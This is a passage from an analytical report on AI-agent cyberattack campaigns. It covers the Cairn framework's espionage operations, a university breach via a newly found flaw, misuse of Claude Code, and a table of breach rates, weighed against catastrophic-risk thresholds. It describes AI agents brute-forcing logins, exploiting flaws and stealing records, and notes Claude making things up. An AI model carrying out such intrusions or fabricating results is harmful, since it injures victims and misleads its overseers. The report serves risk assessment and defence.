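Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) relays Unit 42's account of 25 Cairn operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations. Seven of the organisations were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the purpose was to collect intelligence for China, and believes one person or a small team ran all the operations. The attackers often typed little more than the target's web address and a one-line goal. They gained unauthorised access or took data at 10 organisations.

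The agents ran on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 or one of two DeepSeek models. GLM-5.2 completed an average of only 11 of the 32 steps to a full takeover of AISI's simulated corporate network. An agent that usually stops that early can evidently still breach real organisations, because it can reach many valuable things long before the last step. The agents mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and old, unfixed flaws. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of targets but not the attacks' complexity.

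People still contributed to these operations. Someone gathered information about a semiconductor equipment supplier's systems before handing the job to an agent. When the cheaper DeepSeek model failed against a target, the attackers appear to have tried again with the stronger one. This kind of human help takes very little skill, since the attacker does not have to know why the first attempt failed. It also offers more than a retry with the same model, because a different model may not have the same weakness.

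The harm was more serious than anything the NorForge victims confirmed. The agents reached more than a million member records at an American teachers' union. The attackers overwrote a live ballot document at an industry standards body. They also found about 500 user records connected to a defence-policy programme.

In the other November case, Amazon researchers found a Cairn installation that an attacker had left open. Help Net Security reports that the attacker, whom Amazon links to China, had given the agents a goal and a list of addresses at East Asian universities. At one university, the agents tried for about 16 hours to get into one server and failed. They then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, which also failed. They finally found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program, and within 11 minutes of starting to examine it they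 could write files on the server.

A person stepped in during only one session, to direct the agents into a second university's network, which ran the same program. The agents had recovered from nearly a day of failure without anyone telling them what to try next. But their activity had been easy to detect for most of that day, and nobody stopped them. A security team that noticed the thousands of failed logins could have ended the attempt before the agents found the flaw.

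### Why the known cases are not typical

Most of these cases came to light because an attacker or an agent made a mistake. NorForge and Amazon found open control panels, Gambit found Aur0ra's exposed server, and the DeepSeek agent revealed its own files. The attacker in the OALABS study kept his agents on someone else's server, and the server's owner copied everything. A careful group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would leave far less for outsiders to find. The known cases therefore probably underrepresent the most capable attackers.

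Unreported failures have the opposite effect, making agents look more reliable than they are. If 200 people tried to use agents for crime and 190 failed, the other ten would probably account for nearly all the news reports. The number of known campaigns is therefore a poor guide to how often agents help. Success rates within a campaign are better evidence when investigators can also see the failed attempts, but these rates vary widely.

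| Campaign | Targets | Breached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code (Anthropic) | about 30 | a small number | unclear |
| DeepSeek agent (Unit 42, July 2026) | over 460 | at least 3 | about 0.7% |
| Card thefts (Gambit) | up to 100 | 25 to 27 or more | about a quarter |
| Online shops (NorForge) | over 1,200 | over 100 | about 8% |
| Chosen organisations (Unit 42, November 2026) | at least 19 | 10 | about half |

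The investigators counted different things, so these shares can't be used to rank the agents by ability. The 460 targets in the July case are those the agent scanned, and each scan may have taken only moments. In the NorForge case, the agents could spend a day or more on a site, and success meant being able to run code on it. Unit 42's November figure counts any unauthorised access to any part of an organisation, which is a much easier goal.

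The companies behind the reports also have a commercial interest in the subject. Security firms profit from alarm about attacks, and Anthropic used its announcement to recommend AI for defence. The day after publishing, Anthropic corrected its claim that the agent had made thousands of requests per second; it had made thousands in total, often several per second. Still, Anthropic disclosed in the same announcement the embarrassing facts that state-backed attackers had misused Claude and that Claude had made things up. The NorForge case has the best outside support, because Reuters itself examined the attacker's activity and contacted the victims.

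Some of the autumn reports may overlap. Four security companies documented attacks that used Cairn within about two months, and Gambit and NorForge may be describing the same person when they each report a thief who stole large numbers of payment cards. Cairn may also appear in so many reports partly because careless users leave its control panels open for researchers to find. Google's analysts say attackers are experimenting with their own agent software, which would be harder for researchers to find.

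### Many weak targets and one hard one

If an attacker's AI agents break into 8% of 1,200 websites, it doesn't follow that they would have an 8% chance of breaking into a power grid. The breached sites may have been the weakest ones, and the 8% would then reflect how many online shops have poor security.

The November cases are more informative because the attackers were targeting particular organisations. The attackers Unit 42 described got into about half of their targets, which suggests that agents can do more than break into whichever shops are easiest. Persistence can also work against a single organisation. One university held out for nearly a day before the agents got in through a flaw in a different program. A large organisation runs many programs, so an attacker who needs only one way in can treat it as many targets. The same would be true of a power company's office network, though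 less so of the few closely guarded machines that control the power supply.

Breaking into a system is also only the start of a catastrophic attack. The SharkNinja break-in reached a product support site, and the defence-policy break-in reached a list of registered users. None of these accounts describes an agent taking control of industrial machinery, as the newer version of Mythos Preview did in AISI's simulation. The financial harm is also far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. If each of the 600,000 stolen card records caused a loss of $1,000, which is surely too high, the total would be $600 million, or 0.3% of even $200 billion.

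Shared software is the most plausible way that attacks on many weak targets could lead to a much larger disaster. Amazon's researchers believe the attacker used the same unknown flaw to get into the second university. Two breaches are very weak evidence that anyone could do this on a catastrophic scale, but they show how an agent's success at one place can carry over to another.

The known attackers have also mostly used models much weaker than the best available. In the 2026 cases where investigators could identify the models, the attackers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-5.2 and several versions of DeepSeek. None of the identified models was GPT-6.2 Astra, which never failed on AISI's Zero Energy network. The lack of a recorded agent attack on a hard, high-value target is therefore only weak evidence that current agents could not carry one out. It is somewhat better evidence that people with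 access to the strongest models have not tried, or that the companies running those models have stopped them.
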